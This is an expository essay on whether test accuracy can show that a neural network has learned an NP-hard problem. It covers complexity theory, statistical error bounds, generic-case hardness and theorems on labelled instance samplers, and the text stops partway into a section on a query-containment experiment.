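# Can training and test distributions certify that a neural network has learned an NP-hard problem?

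## What it means for a network to have learned an NP-hard problem

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves one of these problems quickly on every input. Over the past decade researchers have nonetheless trained neural networks on them. They usually generate many instances (concrete inputs, such as one formula or one map of cities), label each with its correct answer, train the network on most of them and score it on the rest. A high score can mean that the network solves the problem, or only that it works on the kind of instance the generator produces.

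In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) trained a network on conjunctive query containment, an NP-hard problem from database theory. The task is to decide whether one query's results are contained in another's in every possible database. The network reached 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 pairs of queries that it had not seen in training. This made them "suspicious" because the model was plain, so they had an exact solver label all 537,477,120 pairs of queries with two conditions each, and tested the network again. Its accuracy fell, even though a program that always outputs "no" scores above 90% on that set. It fell further on larger pairs, half of them "yes" and half "no". They concluded that the network had learned to exploit a property of the generator.

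Had it learned query containment? That depends on what "learned" claims, and people use the word for claims of very different strength.

### Satisfiability and its versions

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example of such a problem. An instance is a formula over variables that are each true or false, for example

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause has at least one true item in it. Try a = true. The second clause then forces c to be true, and the third forces b to be false. All three clauses hold, so the formula is satisfiable.

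Adding two more clauses, (¬a ∨ b) and (a ∨ c), makes the formula unsatisfiable. Whether a is true or false, b and c must both be true, which (¬b ∨ ¬c) rules out.

(Formulas with at most two items per clause, like these, are in fact an easy special case, with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time: its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The hardness starts at three items per clause, a version known as 3-SAT. A network trained and tested only on two-item clauses could score 100% without ever having met the hard problem.)

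The decision version of SAT asks whether a satisfying assignment exists, and the search version asks for one. An optimisation version asks for an assignment that makes as many clauses true as possible. For the five-clause formula, the maximum is four. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) describes similar versions of the travelling salesman problem. The decision version asks whether there is a route no longer than x, the optimisation version asks for the shortest route, and a counting version asks how many routes are shorter than x.

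For an exact solver, decision and search are about equally hard. Given a program that decides SAT, we can set a to true and check whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it is, we keep that value; if not, we set a to false. We then repeat this for b and the remaining variables. If the formula is satisfiable and has n variables, we find a satisfying assignment after n checks. Similarly, we can use the decision version of the route problem to find the shortest route length by testing values of x and halving the range each time.

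This equivalence is much less useful when the solver sometimes errs. A solver with 99% accuracy and independent errors answers 100 questions correctly only about 37% of the time. The questions are also about formulas with some variables already set, which may look quite unlike those in the training set. A good score on the decision version therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on search.

### Certificates, and the asymmetry between "yes" and "no"

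A satisfying assignment is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets anyone check one answer quickly. NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers all have such certificates. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program V such that the answer to an instance x is "yes" exactly when V(x, w) accepts for some string w whose length is at most polynomial in the length of x. The class coNP consists of the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped, so its "no" answers have short certificates.

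A two-line argument was enough to certify that the five-clause formula is unsatisfiable. In general, a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments to rule out, and nobody knows a kind of proof that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. NP ≠ coNP is the conjecture that no such kind of proof exists. Optimisation has the same gap. A route proves that a route of its length exists, but as Aaronson (2017) points out in *P=?NP*, a survey of the P versus NP problem, no single route proves that it is the shortest.

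If a neural solver outputs an assignment, a few lines of code can check it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" gives the user nothing to check. Anyone who finds a satisfying assignment can still prove that answer wrong.

Problems in NP connect to one another through reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP itself. The Cook–Levin theorem, from the early 1970s, established that SAT is NP-complete. The idea of the proof is that any checking program can become a circuit of logic gates, and each gate can become a few clauses. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, for instance, turns into

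(¬c ∨ a) ∧ (¬c ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b)

which is true exactly when c equals "a and b". One more clause demands that the final output be true, and the resulting formula is satisfiable precisely when some certificate passes the check.

So a network that classified every SAT formula correctly could also solve many other problems, given suitable translations. It could factor large integers or, to take one of Aaronson's examples, find a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis up to a billion lines long, if one exists.

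### Five claims under one word

The network's output on instance x is f(x), the correct answer is L(x), and the size of x in bits is n. "The network has learned the problem" can mean any of the following.

1. It is correct on all instances of all sizes: f(x) = L(x) for every x. A single wrong answer, at any size, refutes this. No finite test can confirm it, so the support would have to come from a proof.

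2. It is correct on all instances of one size. A single wrong answer at that size refutes this, and errors at other sizes don't matter. Here an exhaustive test could settle the question, but only for tiny instances. Twenty variables already allow 9,120 different three-item clauses, and therefore about 10²⁰⁸ different formulas of 85 clauses.

3. It always comes within a stated factor of the optimum, say with routes at most 5% longer than the shortest. To refute this nobody needs to know the shortest route. It is enough to exhibit one instance and a route so short that the network's is more than 5% longer. This is still a worst-case claim, meaning one about every instance, and it can be nearly as ambitious as exact correctness: for many NP problems, Aaronson notes, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a reasonable factor unless P = NP, where P is the class of problems that polynomial-time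 algorithms decide.

4. It is correct with high probability under a stated distribution D: for x drawn from D, f(x) = L(x) with probability at least 1 − ε. One wrong answer refutes nothing here. A sample from D does, if its error rate lies too far above ε for chance to explain.

5. It is a useful heuristic: on the instances that some user has, it gives better answers than the available alternatives, or equally good ones sooner. Wrong answers are compatible with this. What refutes it is a fair comparison in which an ordinary solver does just as well on the same hardware in the same time.

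The query-containment network failed to solve all instances of one very small size, but the claim that it is right about 94% of the time on pairs from its own generator still held. Yehuda and colleagues use "solve" more loosely than a complexity theorist would, to mean solving exactly or with some level of error. A score on held-out instances from the same generator directly tests the claim about a distribution. It can also refute the claims about every instance, but it can support them only when combined with a further argument.

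### Why correctness at every size is implausible

Circuit theory gives a strong reason to doubt the first of these claims before anyone runs a test. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard notation, in which SIZE[T(n)] is the class of problems that circuits with on the order of T(n) gates can decide, given a separate circuit for each input length n. The class P/poly is the union of SIZE[nᵏ] over all k, which contains every problem that polynomial-size circuits can decide. The circuits for different lengths don't have to be related, and there doesn't have to be a practical way to find them.

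An equivalent definition uses advice, which Broersma and colleagues describe as an extra input to a program that may depend on the length of the instance but not on the instance itself. P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can decide with advice of polynomial length. A trained network fits this description rather well, with the weights as the advice and the forward pass as the program.

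Suppose that for every n, a network with polynomially many weights in n could decide every SAT instance of size n. Computers store weights to a limited number of digits, so a small circuit can do each addition and multiplication in the network, and a polynomial-size circuit can do the whole computation. SAT would then be in P/poly, and so would all of NP, since every problem in NP reduces to SAT.

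Around 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that if SAT had small circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes that extends NP by alternating "there is" with "for all". A problem in NP asks whether there is a w that passes some check. A problem at the second level can ask whether, for every x, there is a y such that the pair (x, y) passes. If SAT had small circuits, fixing variables one at a time would turn them into a small circuit C that outputs a suitable y for each x that has one. The question could then be rewritten to ask whether there is a small circuit C such that, for every x, the pair (x, C(x)) passes, which puts "there is" before "for all". Repeating this swap would reduce longer alternations to the second level.

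Theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely, and according to Aaronson, most of them conjecture that NP is not contained in P/poly. As far as anyone knows, this conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP. A proof seems distant, because nobody has yet ruled out polynomial-size circuits even for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

The argument doesn't depend on how the networks are trained, so more data or a better optimiser can't get around it. If a deterministic polynomial-time procedure produced the networks, including their training labels, then P would equal NP outright. Weights of unlimited precision would get around the argument in theory. Broersma and colleagues object to one such proposal because NP problems would require exponentially growing precision, which amounts to exponentially growing memory.

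Suppose someone gives the all-sizes claim a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, which seems generous, and estimates that a network relying on some shortcut would get a perfect score on this test one time in ten. A perfect score then raises the claim's probability about tenfold, to 1%. The other 99% is the probability that the test lacked the instances on which the network fails. The score is therefore evidence about the test as well as about the network. The test is also suspect for a separate reason, because no efficient generator of labelled instances can reach every instance unless NP = coNP.

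If NP is not in P/poly, then any family of polynomial-size networks for SAT fails at infinitely many input sizes, but the circuit argument guarantees only one formula at each of those sizes on which the network fails. Average-case complexity addresses how common the failures are under distributions that someone can sample from.

### One fixed size

The circuit argument also does not apply to any single input size. As Broersma and colleagues point out, an exponentially long advice string can list the answers to all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. Such a table becomes impractical as n grows, but its length is constant for any fixed n. A table for all 537,477,120 query pairs in the experiment above would take one bit per pair, or about 67 megabytes, which is less than many neural networks occupy. A network that answered all of those pairs correctly would therefore not contradict any conjecture.

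For 300-bit inputs the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a far smaller circuit might do the same job. Knowing whether running time grows polynomially or exponentially doesn't settle whether a problem is feasible at a particular n. Aaronson accepts that NP problems could turn out to take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or 1.0000001ⁿ. The first is hopeless even at n = 2, while the second is only about 1.1 when n is a million. Existing algorithms already do much better than trying every assignment. A randomised method for 3-SAT from 1999 takes on the order of (4/3)ⁿ steps for n variables, which at 100 variables is roughly 3 × 10¹² instead of 10³⁰.

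No general theorem therefore rules out the claim that a network is correct on every formula with 100 variables. The claim still needs evidence, and there are too many formulas to test them all.

### Models that can compute for longer

The networks discussed so far perform a fixed amount of computation, determined by their size. Language models can perform more by generating intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before the answer, and they can generate more of it for larger instances.

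Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what a chain of thought adds in principle to the transformer, the architecture behind essentially all large language models. Without a chain of thought, and with numerical precision that grows as the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can recognise only problems in TC⁰. This subset of P contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can decide when they may also use majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that transformers with polynomially many intermediate steps recognise exactly the problems in P, while a logarithmic number of steps adds little. Li and colleagues proved that if the model may differ from one input length to the next, T steps are enough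 to express any circuit of size T, so polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P/poly.

Allowing polynomially many steps raises the limit on what a model can compute to the point where the Karp–Lipton argument applies to SAT. If a model decided SAT at every input size in that many steps, NP would be in P/poly, and if it did so with one fixed set of weights, P would equal NP.

If the number of steps has no limit, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, so they can check all 2ⁿ assignments one by one. Correctness at every size then no longer conflicts with any conjecture, because the running time grows exponentially instead of the network. But real models have a bounded context window, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256k tokens as an example. At one token per assignment, brute force fills such a window at 18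 variables. A (4/3)ⁿ method, ignoring its polynomial factors, would fill it at about 43. Software around the model can store intermediate results elsewhere, which eases the memory limit but doesn't shorten the search.

These results also concern which weights exist, and training may not find them. Li and colleagues did train transformers on four tasks, including composing permutations and computing the output of a given circuit. They found that a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on the tasks that are hard to parallelize, especially for shallow models. But polynomial-time algorithms can solve all four tasks.

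A claim that a model of this kind is correct needs a step budget T(n), within which the model must correctly answer every instance of size n. A wrong answer refutes the claim, and so does a run that uses up T(n) steps without reaching an answer. If a test report omits the budget or drops the runs that hit it, readers can't tell which claim the score is meant to support.

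## What a test sample can show about rare hard instances

If a neural solver answers every instance in a test set correctly, we can use statistics to calculate an exact upper limit on its error rate under the distribution D from which the test instances came. This requires no theory of how the network works and no conjecture about P and NP.

### The binomial bound

Let p be the solver's error rate under D, that is, the probability that it gets an instance drawn from D wrong. Suppose the N test instances are independent draws from D, their labels are correct, and nobody used them to train or choose the solver. Then the number of errors K follows a binomial distribution:

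P(K ≤ k) = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i instances out of N. After seeing k errors, we look for the largest p at which this probability is still 5%. With any higher error rate, so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. This value of p is the exact upper bound at 95% confidence.

With no errors, only the term (1 − p)ᴺ remains. Setting it to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N.

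(The 95% describes the method. If many people tested many solvers this way, at most 5% of them would calculate a bound below the true error rate. The probability that one particular solver is good also depends on what we believed about it beforehand.)

If the solver makes no errors in 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 3 errors in 10,000. Suppose that D also produces hard instances, on which this solver always fails, with probability one in a million. The chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%, so the solver will almost certainly get a perfect score. The bound is true, since the real error rate is 300 times lower. But in 100 million uses, the solver will encounter about 100 hard instances and fail on all of them.

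A solver with no errors would produce the same test result. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tested solver must answer 3 million reliably labeled instances without an error. If an exact solver takes a minute per label, labeling them would take nearly six years on one processor.

The bound also depends on how the sample is drawn and used. If a developer tries 1,000 networks on the same test set and keeps one with a perfect score, the bound rises from 3/N to about 10/N, provided the developer chose all 1,000 before testing any of them. (The 5% chance of error has to be divided among 1,000 networks, and the natural logarithm of 0.05/1,000 is about −9.9.) The draws must also be independent, so 10,000 variants of 100 original instances do not count as N = 10,000. And if the labelling program gives up on some instances and the tester drops them, the sample comes from a different distribution,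 probably with fewer hard instances.

### Other sizes, other generators and common answers

The bound applies only to D. If a second distribution D′ assigns each instance at most r times its probability under D, then the error rate under D′ is at most r times the error rate under D. With r = 1,000, the bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.3, which is too weak to be of much use. If D′ can produce instances that D never produces, no such r exists, and the sample gives no bound on the error rate under D′.

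A change of size is always a case of this kind, because no formula has both 100 and 101 variables. A program that is correct at 100 variables and guesses at random at 101 would pass every test on 100-variable formulas. Few people would expect a trained network to behave like that, but their reason would be experience with networks, not the test sample. Complexity theorists require much more than accuracy at one size. In *Average-Case Complexity*, a monograph by Bogdanov and Trevisan, an algorithm counts as a heuristic with error probability at most δ only if its error rate is at most δ(n) at every size n.

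A larger sample doesn't help here. With 500,000 test pairs, the query-containment experiment measured the network's accuracy to within about 0.07 percentage points, but only for pairs from the same generator.

Accuracy is also misleading when one answer is much more common. If only 1% of instances have the answer "yes", a program that always outputs "no" is 99% accurate but misses every "yes" instance. Even a perfect score on 10,000 such instances gives weaker evidence about the "yes" instances than about the whole sample. Only about 100 of them are "yes" instances, so the rule of three bounds the error rate on those at about 3%, a hundred times the bound for the whole sample. A test report therefore needs to count instances and errors separately for each answer.

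### Hard problems with few hard instances

The hard instances of an NP-hard problem can be so rare that a decent sample may contain none. The theory of generic-case complexity shows how rare they can be. *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* introduced the idea for problems about infinite groups. Many of these problems have no algorithm that solves every input, even though simple methods usually work.

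*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) calls a set of inputs generic if the fraction of all inputs of size at most n that belong to the set tends to 1 as n grows, and negligible if that fraction tends to 0. A problem is generically solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and finishes in polynomial time on a generic set. On the remaining inputs, the algorithm may run forever.

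Even the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, passes this test in one standard version, although no algorithm can decide it in general. In this version, the programs are Turing machines that crash if they try to move past the left end of their tape. The algorithm runs a machine until it halts, crashes or repeats a state. It answers "yes" if the machine halted and "no" if it crashed, and otherwise loops forever. A randomly chosen machine with many states mostly keeps entering new ones, so its position on the tape behaves like a random walk. Half of all machines crash at the first step, and almost all of the rest crash before they repeat a state.

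For 3-SAT the algorithm is even cruder. Three variables allow eight clauses that differ only in which variables they negate. Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments, so a formula that contains all eight is unsatisfiable. The algorithm outputs "no" if it finds these eight clauses on the first three variables, and otherwise loops forever. Gilman and colleagues write formulas as strings, with variables as binary numbers, and show that the fraction of strings on which this algorithm fails shrinks exponentially as the strings get longer.

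If the program answers "no" instead of looping forever, it outputs "no" on every formula. Its accuracy on this distribution still tends to 100%, even though it never finds a satisfying assignment.

This result depends heavily on the distribution. The eight clauses eventually appear because short variable names recur often in random strings. A rough count suggests that a formula needs tens of thousands of clauses before the algorithm succeeds more than half the time. Other ways of drawing random formulas keep the number of clauses proportional to the number of variables, and the trick is useless on those formulas.

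Generic-case complexity also excludes an algorithm's running time on rare inputs. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/n of inputs and n² steps on the rest is generically fast, although its mean running time is exponential.

*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) reviews results on how few errors a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem can make as the input length n grows. If the number of errors at each length grew only polynomially for even one such problem, P would equal NP. If it stayed below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Unless the hierarchy collapses, then, the errors must be numerous, at least at infinitely many lengths. But there are 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so numerous errors can still be a tiny fraction of them.

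Padding shows how small the fraction of hard instances can be in an NP-complete problem. Each SAT instance x is followed by a string of ones about as long as the square of x's length. The padded problem is still NP-complete, because anyone who could solve it efficiently could solve SAT efficiently by adding the ones first. Yet almost no string of length n has the right form, and the answer for all the others is "no", so at most about 2 to the power √n inputs can be hard. For n = 10,000 bits, that is at most about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, out of roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ inputs. A uniform sample of any feasible size would almost certainly contain none of them.

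Padded SAT is artificial, and the example doesn't show how common hard instances are under the distributions people use. But it does show that a large random test can miss failures even when the problem is NP-hard.

### The case for the distribution in use

A company that plans delivery routes every morning needs a solver that works on the maps its customers generate, and a test on a sample of those maps measures directly how well it does. The company doesn't need a solver that is right about every possible map, and requiring that would rule out every fast solver, including the conventional ones. If hard instances occur once in a million, most users can accept that unless a single failure is very expensive.

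Conventional SAT solvers show that this attitude can work. Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that these solvers need exponential time on random formulas but solve a huge variety of industrial ones, and that engineers used them to help validate Intel's Core i7 processor. The two researchers suggest that industrial formulas are easier because they describe systems that people designed, with many repeated parts, so a short program could generate the whole formula.

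A quasi-polynomial-time method for all highly compressible formulas would prove NEXP = EXP, which theorists doubt. Some formulas are also very easy to describe but very hard for these solvers, such as those stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. Compressibility may help explain why solvers succeed on many real instances, but having structure doesn't by itself make an instance easy.

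Machine learning can exploit such structure without anyone having to understand it first. Khalil, Morris and Lodi (2022), in *MIP-GNN*, trained a graph neural network to predict which value each yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem tends to take in near-optimal solutions. CPLEX, a commercial solver, uses these predictions to choose where to search next. On all ten sets of one problem, CPLEX found good solutions sooner with this guidance than with its default settings. On a second problem, in network design, it found a better final solution with guidance on 81% of test instances.

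They also reply to the theorem that efficient generators of labelled instances miss part of the problem unless NP = coNP. They write that its practical meaning is unclear because real-world instances "are rarely worst-case ones". This seems right, since a theorem about what a generator must leave out doesn't show that anybody needs the missing part. But the instances in their own experiments came from generators designed to be realistic, so their results are weak evidence about how often real users meet hard cases. Each problem set also had only 100 test instances, and a sample that small will miss a type of instance that makes up 1% of the distribution 37% of the time.

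Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, gave the language model GPT-5.2 a set of 64 training and 32 validation instances from a hidden distribution. The model guessed at some recurring structure, wrote a program to measure it in the training instances, and then wrote a solver that used the measurements. It revised its candidate programs over several rounds based on their validation scores. The final solver is ordinary code that runs without the language model. In one travelling salesman distribution, for example, all cities lie on two nearly parallel lines, and the solver sorts the cities, travels along one line and returns along the other.

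The experiments covered 21 distributions across seven problems, with 500 held-out instances each. Average quality was 0.971, where 1 is optimal, and the solvers ran about 345 times faster than Gurobi, another commercial solver. The solvers also did well on instances built by others. A 2025 competition used the dominating set problem, in which the task is to pick as few points of a network as possible so that every other point is next to a chosen one. The generated solver gave valid answers on all 100 private instances, taking 2.9 seconds on average. Competition entries found sets about 3% smaller but took 75 to 125 times as long.

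This is good evidence that a solver is a useful heuristic, but much weaker evidence that it has learned the problem. On five of the 21 distributions, the generated solvers never found an optimal solution. On one colouring task they scored 0.8, the score for using five colours where four suffice, while an exact solver found the optimum every time in about a tenth of a second.

Koganti and colleagues also prove that, from m samples, a learner can find a program whose expected running time is within B·√((ℓ + 1)·ln 2 / 2m) of the best among programs of at most ℓ bits that run for at most B steps. But the theorem considers only programs that are already correct, so it concerns speed alone. The bound is also very loose. For a one-kilobyte program and 64 samples, it allows an excess of more than six times B, which excludes nothing because every program considered stops within B steps. The evidence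 for the generated solvers therefore has to come from the held-out tests.

### When the distribution is unknown, changes or has an opponent

The argument for testing on the distribution in use assumes that the tester knows that distribution, but the binomial bound requires only a random sample from it. A random sample from the company's records is enough, even if nobody can describe the process that produced them. Using a generator written to imitate those records requires separate evidence that it matches them where the solver is likely to fail.

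The distribution also has to stay the same, and small changes can matter a lot. Koganti and colleagues took nine of their graph distributions and randomly renumbered the points in each test instance. This left the graphs, and hence the optimal scores, unchanged. Average quality fell from 0.945 to 0.867, and nearly all of the loss came from two distributions on which the solvers had previously found the optimum on every test instance. If those two account for the whole loss, their average quality fell from 1 to about 0.77 and 0.54. For either of them, the rule of three would have put the rate of non-optimal answers below 0.6%, and that bound was correct for the original numbering. Quality hardly changed for the other seven solvers, which suggests that they relied on the structure of the graphs. A perfect score on the original instances could not show which solvers did so.

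Khalil and colleagues also found mixed results when they applied a model trained on one set of instances to three other sets of the same problem. It did as well as or better than models trained on those sets in two cases and clearly worse in the third. Koganti and colleagues warn that specialised solvers may do worse when the distribution shifts. In the earlier example, making hard instances 1,000 times as common would raise the number of failures in 100 million uses from about 100 to about 100,000.

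The final condition is that nobody is choosing inputs to make the solver fail. Cryptography is the clearest case where people do choose hard inputs. Hemaspaandra and Williams mention formulas that encode factoring the product of two large random primes, which many people would like to solve and current solvers can't. Making a neural solver fail may be much easier. If it fails on one input in a million, someone who can run a copy of it and recognise a wrong answer needs about a million random tries to find a failure. At ten milliseconds per try, that takes less than three hours, and the opponent can then submit the same instance repeatedly.

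## Why efficient generators of labelled instances miss part of the problem

The binomial bound takes the generator of the test instances as given. Yehuda and colleagues proved that, unless NP = coNP, no efficient generator can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem together with its correct answer.

A labelled sampler is a randomised procedure S that takes a size n and a string r of random bits, and outputs an instance x of size n with its correct answer. It is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n, and complete if at least one r produces each instance of size n.

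A simple labelled sampler for SAT could flip a coin. On heads, it picks an assignment, writes down random clauses that are true under it, and labels the formula satisfiable. On tails, it writes down all eight possible clauses on three variables, which no assignment can satisfy together, adds random clauses, and labels the formula unsatisfiable. The labels are always right, and the sampler never has to solve a formula. The first branch can reach every satisfiable formula, because the sampler may pick an assignment that satisfies it. The second branch misses every unsatisfiable formula that lacks such a set of eight clauses. We could add branches for other contradictions, but if NP ≠ coNP, an efficient sampler will miss some unsatisfiable formulas however many branches we add.

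### Random bits as certificates

Suppose an NP-hard problem L had an efficient and complete sampler S, and take any instance x whose answer is "no". Since S is complete, some string r makes it output x with the label "no". S never mislabels an instance, so anyone who has r can verify the answer by running S on it. S runs in polynomial time, so it reads only polynomially many random bits and the check is quick. The string r is therefore a certificate for the "no" answer, and "yes" answers have certificates of the same kind, so L would be in both NP and coNP. Since every problem in NP reduces to L, they would all have short certificates for their "no" answers, and NP would equal coNP.

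Yehuda and colleagues derive their theorem from a similar result that Laura Sanchis proved in 1990, when she studied how to generate test cases for NP-hard problems. The proof doesn't depend on neural networks, so it applies equally to benchmarks for conventional solvers.

For SAT, the unavoidable gap is entirely on the "no" side, because the coin-flipping sampler can generate every satisfiable formula. The "no" half of a sampler is in effect a method of proof, in which r is the proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. It misses the unsatisfiable formulas that have no short proof by that method.

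For any single formula, some sampler can output it with the correct answer, because a sampler can store both. The pigeonhole formulas are very hard for many solvers but trivial to generate with the right label, because we already know that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes. An efficient sampler must miss infinitely many instances, since a stored table could supply any finite number of missing ones. The theorem doesn't identify any of the missed instances, and they need not be the ones that are hard for solvers.

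### What kind of task remains

If the training and test data come only from S, they contain none of the missing instances. The network then has the narrower task of deciding which label S gives to an instance that S can produce. Yehuda and colleagues point out that S's random bits certify both yes and no answers, so the sampled task is in both NP and coNP. It is therefore not NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

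Their example is the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to one another. This problem is NP-hard in general, but suppose a sampler produces only planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Five fully connected points can't be drawn that way, so no planar graph has a clique of more than four. A program can therefore solve the problem by checking every group of four points, of which a graph with 100 points has about 3.9 million. A network with a perfect score on such graphs would have learned a problem with a simple polynomial-time solution.

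A task that is not NP-hard can still be extremely difficult. One example is deciding whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit. The complete list of the number's prime factors certifies either answer, so the problem lies in both NP and coNP, yet nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. A sampler can produce labelled instances by multiplying primes it has picked. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), efficient samplers can produce labelled instances that no efficient solver handles reliably. The paper's abstract calls the sampled task an "easier sub-problem", which is true only in a technical sense, because the theorem covers tasks as easy as finding cliques in planar graphs and as hard as breaking a cipher.

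The corollary also needs care because the sampled task, unlike a usual decision problem, doesn't define the right answer on instances that S never outputs. The task consists of two disjoint sets, both in NP: Y, the instances that S can output with the label "yes", and N, those it can output with the label "no".

The corollary still holds for many-one reductions, the kind defined earlier, which translate each instance into a single instance of the other problem. If such a reduction sent every satisfiable formula into Y and every unsatisfiable one into N, then for any unsatisfiable formula φ, some random bits would make S output the translation of φ with the label "no". Those bits would certify that φ is unsatisfiable, so NP would again equal coNP.

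A Turing reduction is less restrictive, because it is a program that can query a solver for the other problem many times and combine the answers, as in the method that finds a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time. Some queries may be instances outside Y and N, where a network trained on S could output anything. Suppose the program nevertheless always decided SAT correctly. To certify that a formula is unsatisfiable, we would list the program's queries and back each answer with random bits. No such bits exist for queries outside Y and N. A checker can't distinguish those queries from ones where we left the bits out to hide a wrong answer, so the argument fails.

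Shimon Even, Alan Selman and Yacov Yacobi conjectured in 1984 that no pair of disjoint NP sets is NP-hard in this wider sense. They wanted to know whether breaking a public-key cipher could be NP-hard. Their conjecture implies NP ≠ coNP, because if the two classes were equal, the satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas would form an NP-hard pair. Nobody knows whether NP ≠ coNP implies the conjecture. So NP ≠ coNP alone isn't known to rule out a program that solves SAT by repeatedly calling a solver that is correct only on sampled instances.

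### Zero probability and small probability

The theorem concerns instances that a sampler can never produce. In practice, an instance that turns up once in 10³⁰ draws will also be missing from the training data.

A tiny change to a sampler can therefore determine whether it is complete. Suppose we change any efficient sampler so that, once in a trillion draws, it outputs a uniformly random instance labelled "no" without checking. Every instance now has some chance of appearing. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a few of the labels will be wrong. But a training set of 15 million instances would almost certainly be the same as before.

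The missing share can also be tiny. Faragó (2016), in *Roughly Polynomial Time*, studied paddable problems, in which we can attach extra information to any instance without changing its answer and then read that information back. All known natural NP-complete problems seem to be paddable. He proved that after a suitable re-encoding of the instances, a polynomial-time method answers all but an exponentially small share of them. It outputs "don't know" on the rest and never gives a wrong answer.

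The construction is easy to follow for strings of zeros and ones. From a problem L, Faragó defines a new problem H:

- If a string contains an odd number of ones, the answer is "yes".
- If the number is even and the string is not some shorter string x written twice, the answer is "no".
- If the string is x written twice, the answer is L's answer on x.

L and H reduce to each other and both are paddable, so by a theorem of Berman and Hartmanis there is a one-to-one translation between them that runs in polynomial time in both directions. Under this translation, the difficulty of L lies only in the repeated strings. At most 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ strings of length n are repetitions, which at n = 100 is at most about one string in 10¹⁵.

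From this we can build a labelled sampler for L. It draws a random string, skips it if it is a repetition, reads off the answer and translates the string back into an instance of L. The sampler is efficient and never wrong, and it misses only about one instance in 10¹⁵, counting by re-encoded length. But those few include all the hard instances, since Faragó's method classifies everything else, so a network with a perfect score on this data might be unable to solve any hard instance. Faragó also proposes using the construction to generate test instances with guaranteed answers, but instances that his method can classify would be a poor test of a neural solver.

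Yehuda and colleagues have another result that does concern small probabilities. They describe an NP-hard language in which the first bit of an instance nearly always gives the answer, whichever efficient procedure samples the instances. The result rests on a lemma that there is an NP-hard language L₁ whose members any polynomial-time sampler produces with probability at most δ(n), which vanishes as n grows. One way to build the first-bit language from L₁ is to put a bit b in front of every string w. The answer is b if w is outside L₁ and the opposite of b if w is inside. Since efficient samplers almost never produce a w inside L₁, the first bit is almost always right.

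Yehuda and colleagues prove the lemma in a supplement. Their sampler P picks one of the first g(n) randomised programs and runs it for about n^√(log n) steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial. Every polynomial-time sampler P′ is among those programs once n is large enough, so P is at least 1/g(n) times as likely as P′ to output any given string. By an existing theorem, there is another sampler P* whose outputs hardly overlap with those of P at infinitely many sizes. L₁ is the set of strings that P* tends to output and P almost never does. If P outputs a string in L₁ with probability at most ε(n), then P′ does so with probability at most g(n)·ε(n), and g grows slowly enough for this product to tend to zero.

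This shows that efficient samplers rarely produce members of L₁, but the proof does not show that L₁ is NP-hard, and there is reason to doubt that it is. If a polynomial-time translation turned SAT into L₁, an efficient sampler could choose an assignment, generate formulas that the assignment satisfies, and translate them into members of L₁, which would contradict the lemma. The translation could avoid this only by mapping nearly all such formulas to much shorter strings. Until someone settles whether L₁ is NP-hard, the first-bit language illustrates a possible problem but does not establish one.

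### What the query-containment experiment measured

The accompanying experiment used conjunctive queries, which are lists of conditions on the rows of a database. The condition R(x, y, z) matches every row of a table R, while R(x, x, y) matches only rows whose first two entries are equal. If both queries return the first entry, every result of the second is also a result of the first, whatever the database holds.

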